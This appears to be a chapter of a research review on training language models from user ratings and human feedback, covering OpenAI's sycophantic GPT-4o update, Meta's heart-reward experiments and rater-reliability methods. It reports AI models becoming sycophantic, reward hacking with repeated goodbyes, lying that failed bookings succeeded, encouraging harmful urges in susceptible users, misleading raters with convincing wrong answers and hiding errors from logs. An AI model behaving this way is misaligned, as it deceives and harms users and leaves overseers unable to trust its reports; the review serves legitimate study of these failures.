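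OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It gives no figures, but invented ones show how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have 20% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they have 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that each moved 20% of the weight to the ratings would leave the frank answer ahead when tested separately, but the flattering answer would win when they were combined. OpenAI did find that each change looked beneficial by itself.

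Automated tests generally looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, so the trial partly measured the same thing the new reward trained the model to increase. No test before release measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

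OpenAI's explanation became more cautious within days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The later account offers only an "early assessment" that each change may have contributed, and says user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI established that the update included a reward for thumbs ratings and that the updated model was more sycophantic, but it only suspected that the reward caused the sycophancy. Restoring the old version undid every change at once, so the rollback couldn't show which one was responsible. Retraining the model without the thumbs signal would test this directly, but neither account reports such a test.

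OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when its metrics look good, and to take hands-on testing more seriously. It also planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, as some social platforms try to do with surveys. It still considers thumbs ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and it didn't promise to stop using them.

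### Training for hearts at Meta

Meta ran the kind of comparison that OpenAI's accounts lack. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can react to a reply with a heart, called a Love reaction, and do so for about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a chat model that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to predicted hearts, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

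| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The last column shows a clear case of reward hacking. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" are twice as likely as the average message to get one. The model with the highest weight learned to say goodbye, sometimes several times in a row while the user was still typing. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Their tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

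Because the versions were otherwise identical, this is good evidence that the reward caused the changes. It also shows that feedback from a small number of people can change a model's behavior. The 28% increase was from about 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 messages, and the users who leave hearts may not be typical. The scores from the model that predicted hearts were poor at separating factual answers from false ones, and were sometimes low for proper refusals.

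Hearts may still be worth using. People who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using Meta AI in their second week, and predicted hearts closely tracked real ones across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. But people may return to an assistant that flatters them, so neither result shows that the answers were good. Han and colleagues' main remedy was to give hearts a low weight. At a weight of 0.1, they saw no repeated goodbyes, although "bye" still became nearly three times as common. They suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness, but they hadn't yet tried this.

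### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

A cheerful goodbye does little harm. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already tested whether the same kind of training could produce more harmful behavior. They used language models to play the users, which let them control what the users rewarded.

In each round, the current model talked with simulated users, who gave each conversation the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings with KTO, which can learn from good and bad examples without needing two answers to the same prompt, and used the new model in the next round. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developers had trained it to be safe, and tried four settings.

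| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talk resembling therapy | Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use | To encourage the urge |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing about an error | To claim that a failed booking had succeeded |
| Advice about a risky act | A pleasant experience after doing it | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
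| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly with even extreme views |

The model behaved well in nearly all cases at the start but learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

In the booking setting, the model used a tool that always returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it. The model learned to confirm bookings that didn't exist, to question whether the trip was a good idea, or to carry on as if nothing had happened. Reading more carefully wouldn't have helped these users, just as it wouldn't have helped the simulated customers who thanked Kongsilp's agent after it had failed them.

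Most real people wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so the researchers also ran the therapy setting with only a small share of susceptible users. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful urges, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

Even if only 2% of users are susceptible, a model can get more reward by treating them differently. Suppose susceptible users give a reward of 1 for encouragement and 0 for frank advice, and everyone else does the reverse. Giving everyone frank advice gets an average reward of 0.98, and encouraging everyone gets 0.02. A model that can tell the groups apart can get 1.00 by giving each group the response it rewards. If the susceptible group is smaller, the gain is smaller and perhaps slower to learn, but still positive.

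### Two remedies that partly worked

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the data. In the therapy setting, the model scored better on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity but still gave harmful advice. Those tests were weak to begin with, often showing no change in models trained on the ratings and none at all in the model that targeted 2% of users. A developer who relied on them could wrongly conclude that the safety data had solved the problem.

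They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which the filter was less likely to catch. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

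The experiment shows what training on bad feedback can do to a model, but not how often real people give such feedback. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, and they call the risky-advice setting unrealistic. Their descriptions of susceptible users also hinted that these users were gullible, although the model still targeted them when the researchers removed the hint. The results were similar with other models of up to 27 billion parameters, which is still small. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which a trained model misled human raters as evidence from real people.

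### How people rated real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It looked for what it calls "disempowerment", meaning exchanges that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values.

To protect privacy, software read the conversations. A small model screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a larger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a person's. That is a loose standard on such a short scale, so the rates are approximate.

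Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The assistant usually created this risk by validating what the user already believed, such as that the government was spying on them, and seldom by inventing facts. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. In 0.048% of all conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief. In 0.018%, the user showed signs of having acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the assistant had written and then regretting it. These two figures are probably too low, because people may never notice the harm or may not come back to report it.

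The researchers then examined over 500,000 other conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds of risk, and so did those where the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. But the share was well below average when users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, which often included regret. So users did rate harmful conversations lower, but mainly when they had noticed the harm.

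This doesn't prove that the harmful parts caused the high ratings, because each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker answer. People who come for reassurance may also rate generously. Still, a developer who trained on these ratings without other safeguards would reward the risky conversations more than the average one.

Companies usually train on a preference model, which predicts which of several answers people would prefer, instead of on raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random, so the model neither amplified nor corrected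 the preference for disempowering answers that users showed in their ratings.

### Learning from what users write next

A follow-up message can explain what was wrong with an answer, which a thumbs-down can't, and such messages are common. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort the user messages in a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. Users tried again and gave some feedback in 26.5% of the messages, and gave praise in only 1.25%.

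Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite each unsatisfactory answer in light of the user's complaint, then trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original. An AI judge compared the model's answers to real users' questions with ChatGPT's original answers, and training raised the model's win rate from 32.5% to 52.0%. However, a model trained on rewrites produced without the complaints won 46.3%, so most of the gain didn't depend on what users had said. The method also relied on a separate reward model to discard bad rewrites. Without this filtering, the gain was only 2.5 points.

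The same method raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. In that experiment, simulated users pointed out the wrong step in a mathematical solution, using labels from human experts. This shows that a model can learn a lot from brief corrections when they are right, but real users are sometimes mistaken.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to train on follow-ups without a separate reward model. After a user responds, the model looks back at its own answer and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each word if it had known what the user would say. Each word then gets a score:

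score = log(chance of the word, knowing the follow-up ÷ chance of the word, not knowing it)

Suppose someone asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. If the complaint lowers the chance of an unnecessary word from 0.6 to 0.3, the word's score is log(0.5), or about −0.69, and training makes that word less likely in future. After training on 14,000 real conversations, an 8-billion-parameter model improved on every test, including a rise from 83.9% to 85.0% at following precise instructions. A smaller model improved more on some tests but got slightly worse at difficult mathematics and coding prompts.

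None of those tests checked whether the model gave in to users who were wrong. If the model tends to back down when a user wrongly objects to a correct answer, this method would teach it to give the wrong answer before anyone objects. Nobody seems to have tested how often that happens.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that people sometimes praised a model for complying with improper requests, including attempts to get round its safety rules. Training models towards answers that got praise and away from those that got complaints had mixed effects, and lowered one model's score on a set of difficult user questions from 26.0 to as low as 21.3. The researchers also trained models on new answers written by a stronger model, which either saw the complaints or didn't. Showing it the complaints improved the trained models' scores in some cases on short,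 simple questions but lowered them in all four comparisons on the difficult ones. The researchers suggest that the difficult questions already contained clear instructions, and that learning to guess at unspoken wishes made the models follow those instructions less closely.

Many follow-ups express no opinion. *WildReward* (2026) builds reward models from such messages. Under its labelling instructions, "Okay, next question" is neutral, and merely continuing the topic doesn't count as approval. When the user's attitude is unclear, the labeller can judge the answer's quality instead. This keeps examples that Kongsilp's system would have discarded, but their labels reflect the labeller's opinion rather than the user's.

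### Liking agreement is different from being tired

In the acceptance model, people who examine an output approve it only if it is correct. Sycophancy breaks this assumption. Suppose that users who read an answer properly give a thumbs-up to 70% of answers that agree with them and 40% of those that don't, whether or not the answers are correct. If everyone reads properly, answers that agree with the user have a 30-point advantage. If half the users respond at random without reading, the advantage shrinks to 15 points. Well-rested users would therefore push the assistant more strongly towards sycophancy than tired ones.

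Fatigue is also less likely to be a problem with thumbs ratings than with alerts or approval prompts. An analyst has to deal with each alert, and an agent may wait until its user approves a command, but nobody has to rate a chat answer. A tired user will probably skip the rating. That makes ratings scarcer and may change whose opinions they represent, but it shouldn't produce many careless approvals. This is a guess, since none of these studies measured tiredness.

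In their paper on human oversight, Mitchell and colleagues discuss approval fatigue and cite research in which people preferred and trusted sycophantic models over less sycophantic ones. They also cite studies in which people took a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, a shortcut that tired and rested readers might both use. Approval is a poor guide to the truth in all these cases, but breaks and fewer prompts can help only with fatigue. A user who likes agreement will still like it after a rest, so the developer needs a judgement from someone with no stake in the answer, or a check against the facts. Rest also won't help users who can't see that a booking failed, and they need to see the error message.

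Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a different judge for sycophancy. Software examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. It was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back, compared with 9% where they didn't.

The researchers turned these patterns of pushback into artificial conversations about relationships. In training, Claude wrote two responses to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles, so users' approval played no part in the grade. The researchers then had the new model continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved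 on other kinds of personal advice. Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training caused this, because much else changed between the two versions. Because the grader was also a version of Claude, it may have missed some of the same faults as the model it was grading.

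## Raters with too little time or information: controlled experiments

When someone gives a chat answer a thumbs-up, usually nobody checks whether the answer was right. In an experiment, researchers can choose questions whose answers they already know, which lets them measure approval and correctness separately.

### Training on what convinces people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, did this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As in Meta's training on hearts, a reward model learns to predict people's judgements, and developers then train the language model to score well with it.

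They used two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 3,700 words and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all its tests (34 on average).

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One learned from people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other from the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they imitated the raters, who in a pilot had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This crude rule agreed with human raters almost as well (a correlation of 0.59) as the raters agreed with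 one another (0.63).

Then 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Each task had 250 questions. Raters had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and earned more for correct judgments.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
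| Change in outputs approved (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Raters' judgements that were wrong, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed. Each reading question had two possible answers, so a rater who guessed would have been wrong half the time. The raters in the first column ended up being wrong more often than that.

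This happened because the outputs had become harder to judge. The trained reading model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its made-up evidence was more convincing. The trained programming model's faulty programs had a more tangled structure, and some passed every test that a rater wrote. Less effort doesn't explain the result, because raters used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model. They also spent slightly longer on the trained programming model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The three-minute limit probably mattered too, because someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through only about a fifth of the passage in that time.

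Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on the true answers instead of the imitation of human judgement. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled raters far less often. This suggests that the imitation-based reward, rather than training in general, made the other models' mistakes more misleading.

### What the reward model could not see

The reward in the reading task had a more basic fault than imitating hurried people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found what they consider major bugs. The reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but never the passage, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right. The model in training was usually given just the beginning of the passage. They had GPT-4o check the shortened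 passages, and it rated 86–88% of them as lacking enough information to settle the question. In their reruns of the original setup, the trained models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the three experiments, the reading task with the general reward. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance, although it no longer fell during training. So most of the gain depended on having the full passage, but the newer model or the reasoning step also made some difference.

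A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real people can't check a long article in limited time, and that popular training software often shortens inputs. The first point is partly reasonable, since a hurried rater may also judge an argument by how it sounds. But the raters in the study did have the passage, and the paper hadn't mentioned withholding it from the reward model.

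The measurements of human raters still stand, because people did approve more of those models' wrong answers, but it is uncertain how often ordinary RLHF would produce such models. The critics didn't repeat the human part of the study, so we don't know how convincing people would find the repaired model's remaining mistakes. They also did little work on the programming task, where the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. They would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result, so that result is the better evidence of the two.

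### Are newer models' mistakes harder to spot?

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's explanation helps a rater tell right answers from wrong ones. They followed two small open models through the stages of their training. The models' accuracy rose by up to 56 percentage points on school arithmetic problems, but raters did not get better at judging the answers.

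For one model, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers made mistakes harder to catch. Among wrong arithmetic answers that had initially fooled the raters, the share they caught after reading the explanation fell from 72% to 60%. Across seven models, including Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3, the most accurate tended to be among the hardest to check. This may be partly because a strong model fails mainly on hard questions, where any mistake is difficult to see, although the researchers' score is meant to account for difficulty.

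The raters in these comparisons were other language models. To check that they were a reasonable substitute for people, Zhu and colleagues tested 19 students on 40 mathematics problems. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without an explanation and 80.9% with one. The difference is about four judgements, so we can conclude only that the explanations didn't noticeably help. The study supports Wen and colleagues' concern that preference training can hide mistakes, but it didn't measure human approval before and after training, as theirs did.

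### Raters who see only part of the work

A reward model without the passage is an extreme case of a common problem. Someone who rates an AI agent often sees only a log or a summary and has to guess at the rest. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what RLHF does in this situation. The rater, who is never tired or careless, forms a belief about what happened from the log, estimates how good that was, and tends to prefer the log with the higher estimate. A system trained on these preferences learns to maximise how good its work looks to the rater, which may differ from how good it is.

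In one of their examples, an agent can install up to two programs. The first always installs and is worth 1. The agent can stop there or try the second, which succeeds half the time. A success adds 10 and a failure subtracts 5. The agent can hide a failure by switching off error messages, but a hidden failure subtracts 6 instead of 5, because people dislike having failures hidden from them.

If the log mentions only the first program, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure. Stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure leaves a total of −5, so a rater who thinks these are equally likely values such a log at −2.

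| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the first program | 1 | −2 |
| Tries the second and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries the second and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Training favours hiding errors because this looks best to the rater, even though showing them is the best behaviour. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The rater overestimates the work by more than they would if the agent behaved optimally, which makes the work look better.

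A suspicious rater solves this problem but can create another. If the rater thinks a missing message means a hidden failure more than five times in six, showing errors looks better than hiding them. If the second program succeeds only 10% of the time and the rater suspects a hidden failure with a probability of 90%, the agent should stop after the first program. Stopping is worth 1, but the rater values it at −4.4. Trying the second program openly is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly. Training therefore favours an attempt that will probably fail, because it proves that the agent isn't hiding anything. This is overjustification, in which training makes the agent's work worse while reducing how much the rater underestimates it.

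Lang and colleagues prove that in their model, if what happened fully determines the log and training picks a behaviour that looks best but isn't, that behaviour must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The researchers also tried a correction that accounts for what the rater couldn't see. It found the best behaviour in three of four simulated cases where ordinary training failed, though one of those successes was luck. It failed in the example in the table because, when the second program installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. The developer therefore can't infer from the rater's preferences how they value each case. The correction also requires the developer to know what raters believe when they see each log, which is difficult with real people.

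Real raters can struggle with partial records too. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read the text of 29 matched pairs of sessions and judged whether an AI system had followed instructions about how to work or had only said so. They agreed only slightly more than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). By majority vote, they recognised none of the 15 responses that had complied. The study made the task difficult on purpose, so this result doesn't show how raters usually perform.

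### Length, confidence and formatting

Raters who can't check an answer may judge it by features that are easier to see. Wen and colleagues cite studies in which people approved flawed answers because the answers were assertive or long, and another in which a model trained on votes from a question-and-answer site wrote longer but worse replies. A longer answer may explain more, so preferring it isn't always a mistake, but raters are using length as a shortcut when they prefer the longer of two equally good answers.

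Reward models can learn these preferences. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence, despite earlier efforts to remove them. The order of the answers and the characteristic style of particular models also affected the scores. Formatting is a similar risk, because a system can usually change its layout more easily than improve its content. But a biased reward model doesn't prove that raters were biased in the same way, since some of the bias may come from how the model was built or trained.

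Some judgements may not reflect any preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found cases in PRISM, a collection of chat ratings, where identical content had received scores across the entire scale. It suggests that people may have no real opinion about a routine greeting or a simple factual reply, so they score it based on whatever catches their attention. Asking the same rater again later would identify such items, and showing answers in random order would reveal how much order matters.

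### Does judgement get worse over a session?

There is less evidence of rater fatigue here than the frequent discussion of it suggests. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average length of a run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, though the trend was clear for only two of the three people. Agreement fell most steeply in the same late batches. The paper interprets the long runs as labelling on autopilot.

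However, a change in the texts could produce the same pattern. If three labels are equally common and come in random order, the average run is 1.5 labels long. If one label makes up 60% of the texts and the other two 20% each, the average is about 1.8, even when the labeller is perfectly attentive. The fall in agreement makes fatigue more plausible, but harder texts could also lower agreement. Giving each person the batches in a different order would separate these explanations.

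*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) measured how quality declined as people compared pairs of AI answers. Its measure of quality fell by 0.08 an hour for people who picked the better answer, 0.06 for those who used a five-point scale, and 0.03 for those who used the paper's method. Each group had only five people, and each person used only one method, so the differences may reflect the people rather than the methods.

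*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found no reliable decline in accuracy among long-term online workers across three large sets of work, including image descriptions and answers to questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.5% over the whole time workers spent on a task, a drop small enough to be due to chance, and they became faster with practice. The researchers suggest that people may take a break or stop when they feel tired. If so, the result is weak evidence about an analyst in the middle of a shift or a rater with a quota, who can't leave so easily.

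These studies measured how well people labelled but did not train a system on the labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider what such training could do. Suppose fresh raters prefer a careful answer to a soothing one 60% of the time, but strained raters do so only 40% of the time. If strained raters supply three-quarters of the labels, the careful answer wins only 45% of comparisons, and a reward model will learn to prefer the soothing one. Checking whether raters agree won't reveal the problem, because strain shifts many of them in the same direction.

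The paper proposes a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but has no results yet. Testing it on existing data would be hard because preference datasets usually don't record how long raters had been working, whether they had taken breaks or how heavy their workload was.

### Giving raters more time

Wen and colleagues didn't vary their three-minute limit, so they didn't directly test whether more time would help. One result hints that it might not. Their task-specific reward model learned from people who had judged without a time limit, and training with it still raised the share of wrong answers that raters approved from 41% to 65%. But that reward model wasn't given the passage, so it may have had no way to use what those people had taken the time to find out. A proper test would train one model on quick judgements and another on slow ones, both based on the same information, and compare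 the models' true accuracy.

More time also wouldn't help the rater in Lang and colleagues' example, because the error message isn't in the log.

### Help from another model

A second model can act as a critic and point out possible mistakes to the rater. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of such help hadn't tested it on errors subtle enough to mislead people. They tried a different kind of help, a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting faulty programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code, but it did little better than guessing on the model Wen and colleagues had trained.

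Zhu and colleagues tested several ways of rewriting explanations without changing the answers. They scored how well raters judged the answers, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgement. Making the explanations clearer or simpler lowered the score on school arithmetic for all three models they tried, by up to 0.08. Making the explanations sound less certain had little effect, because the models often failed to detect their own errors.

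Adding new information worked better. On mathematics, a model compared the explanation with several alternative solutions and pointed out where they differed, which raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. On factual questions, this comparison gave no consistent benefit, but notes from a stronger model that had checked each claim raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. The raters were again language models, and the fact-checker was much more capable than the small models it checked. A developer with a frontier model may not have a stronger one to check it. These modest gains were also in the raters' accuracy. Zhu and colleagues didn't train a model on the improved judgements, so the experiments don't show whether such help makes a system more accurate.

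### Judging after the consequences are visible

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) delays the rating. Its main example is a shopping chatbot that can see the features of three products, while the customer has to ask. If the customer rates the chat immediately, the chatbot can earn a high rating by saying that a television has the resolution the customer wants when it doesn't. In the paper's method, the customer decides whether to buy, a simulation shows whether the product meets the customer's needs, and the rater then judges the chat. False promises no longer earn high ratings, because they don't change what the simulation shows.

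A language model simulated both the customer and the rater during training. Liang and colleagues then tested the chatbots on 200 people. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on ratings given in hindsight. True utility was −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, with better prices scoring higher.

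| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally at first, but customers of the first chatbot did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. In simulations, training on immediate ratings steadily raised satisfaction while true utility fell, whereas training in hindsight raised both. Training in hindsight also helped outside shopping. On a set of tests for false statements, the original model scored 0.44, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.43 and the hindsight version 0.50.

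This method has the best evidence, among the corrections to human judgement tested here, of improving real results and not just approval. It deals with missing information rather than fatigue, and it suits shopping because the simulation includes exactly what each product can do. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not be enough for decisions whose effects unfold over many stages. The method would also be difficult to apply to a coding agent's silent defects, because the simulation could show the rater a defect's consequences only if it triggered the defect.

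## Estimating how far each judgement can be trusted

A developer who can't give reviewers more time or show them the consequences can keep the reviewers' judgements but give less weight to the careless ones. This resembles inverse propensity weighting for search results, except that the weights depend on the reviewer instead of the result's position. It requires a model of how reviewers respond to good and bad output.

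### Feedback that depends on the learner

People who train a program with praise and criticism tend to give less of both as training goes on. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) point out that tiredness could explain this. The learner's progress could also explain it, because trainers may stop praising behaviour they have come to expect.

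To test whether people's feedback depends on how the learner has been behaving, researchers asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. The dog made three trips, and participants rated each step from −50 to 50. On the first two trips, depending on the group, the dog behaved badly, took a mediocre route that avoided the squares but wasn't the shortest, or took the best route. On the third, every group saw it take the same mediocre route. The first step of that trip averaged 9.8 among people whose dog had behaved badly, −18.3 among those whose dog had taken the mediocre route and −10.8 among those whose dog had taken the best one. The step was identical for all three groups, so people were judging it against the dog's earlier behaviour.

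MacGlashan and colleagues treat feedback as a measure of advantage, the value of an action minus the average value of what the learner currently does. If an action is worth 10 and the learner's usual behaviour is worth 4, the advantage is 6. Once the learner always takes that action, its usual behaviour is also worth 10 and the advantage is 0, so a fully attentive trainer would stop praising it. A system built to rely on constant praise could treat the silence as evidence that the action has become worse, and unlearn it.

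The same ambiguity affects products that developers retrain on live responses. If users praise a new version less, the version may be worse, or the users may expect more or be tired. A method that treats every decline in feedback as carelessness would discount responses from people who are paying attention.

### Estimating error rates from overlapping labels

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating how often each rater makes mistakes when several raters label the same items and nobody knows the right answers. For labels of "accept" and "reject", it gives each rater two numbers: how often they accept correct outputs and how often they accept incorrect ones. If π is the share of outputs that are correct, and raters make mistakes independently, then:

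P(correct, given the labels) ∝ π × P(first rater's label, if correct) × P(second rater's label, if correct) × …

The same product for "incorrect" uses 1 − π, and the two results are scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose half of all outputs are correct. Rater A examines 90% of them and accepts half of the rest. Rater B is tired, examines 20% and accepts 90% of the rest. Under the acceptance model, A accepts 95% of correct outputs and 5% of incorrect ones, while B accepts 92% of correct outputs and 72% of incorrect ones.

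| Rater A | Rater B | Chance that the output is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | 96% |
| Accepts | Rejects | 84% |
| Rejects | Accepts | 6% |
| Rejects | Rejects | 1.5% |

A simple vote would treat the middle two rows as ties. Once we account for the error rates, A's label decides both. An output that A accepts has a 95% chance of being correct before we know B's label. B's acceptance raises that by only one percentage point, while B's rejection lowers it by eleven, because B seldom rejects anything without looking.

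In practice the error rates are unknown, so the method first estimates them from a guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote. It uses those rates to recalculate the chance that each output is correct, then uses those chances to re-estimate the rates, and repeats until the numbers settle. To estimate how often a rater accepts correct outputs, it weights each output by its chance of being correct. For example, if a rater accepted three outputs with chances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and rejected one with a chance of 0.4, the estimated acceptance rate for correct outputs is 2.0/2.4, or 83%.

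Two raters aren't enough, because their labels can combine in four ways, which gives three independent frequencies, and the model has five unknowns (two for each rater, plus π). Three raters give seven frequencies and seven unknowns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method with only two raters, both of them AI classifiers, and anchored the estimates with 400 human labels.

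Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, tested the method on two collections of human preferences between chat answers. They estimated each rater's reliability, inferred the preferred answer, and gave more weight in training to comparisons on which reliable raters agreed. A unanimous vote got a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two vote among equally reliable raters got about 0.51, whereas standard training gives both the same weight.

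They trained two small language models with three common methods, with and without this correction. The correction raised scores in 32 of 36 comparisons, 15 of them by a statistically significant amount, and lowered them slightly in the other four. In a typical case, a model's win rate against an older GPT-4 on difficult questions rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. A much simpler correction, removing the judgements that raters had felt least sure about, raised it to 45.2%, about half the gain. The largest improvements came where ordinary training had gone badly. On another test, ordinary training had cut one model's win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%. With the correction it was 25.6%, still below where it started.

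These were real people's labels, but Huang and colleagues did not measure fatigue. One collection didn't identify its raters, so the researchers used each label's position in the list in place of a rater's identity. In the other, most of the raters with the lowest reliability scores had labelled too few items to judge them by.

### When raters share a shortcut

The method assumes that raters make mistakes independently. Suppose two hurried raters always choose the longer of two answers, a careful third rater always chooses the better one, and the longer answer is better half the time. The hurried raters always agree, while the careful rater agrees with them only half the time. The method fits these data best by treating the longer answer as always right, so it scores the hurried raters as perfect and the careful one as no better than chance. More labels would make this wrong conclusion look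 more certain.

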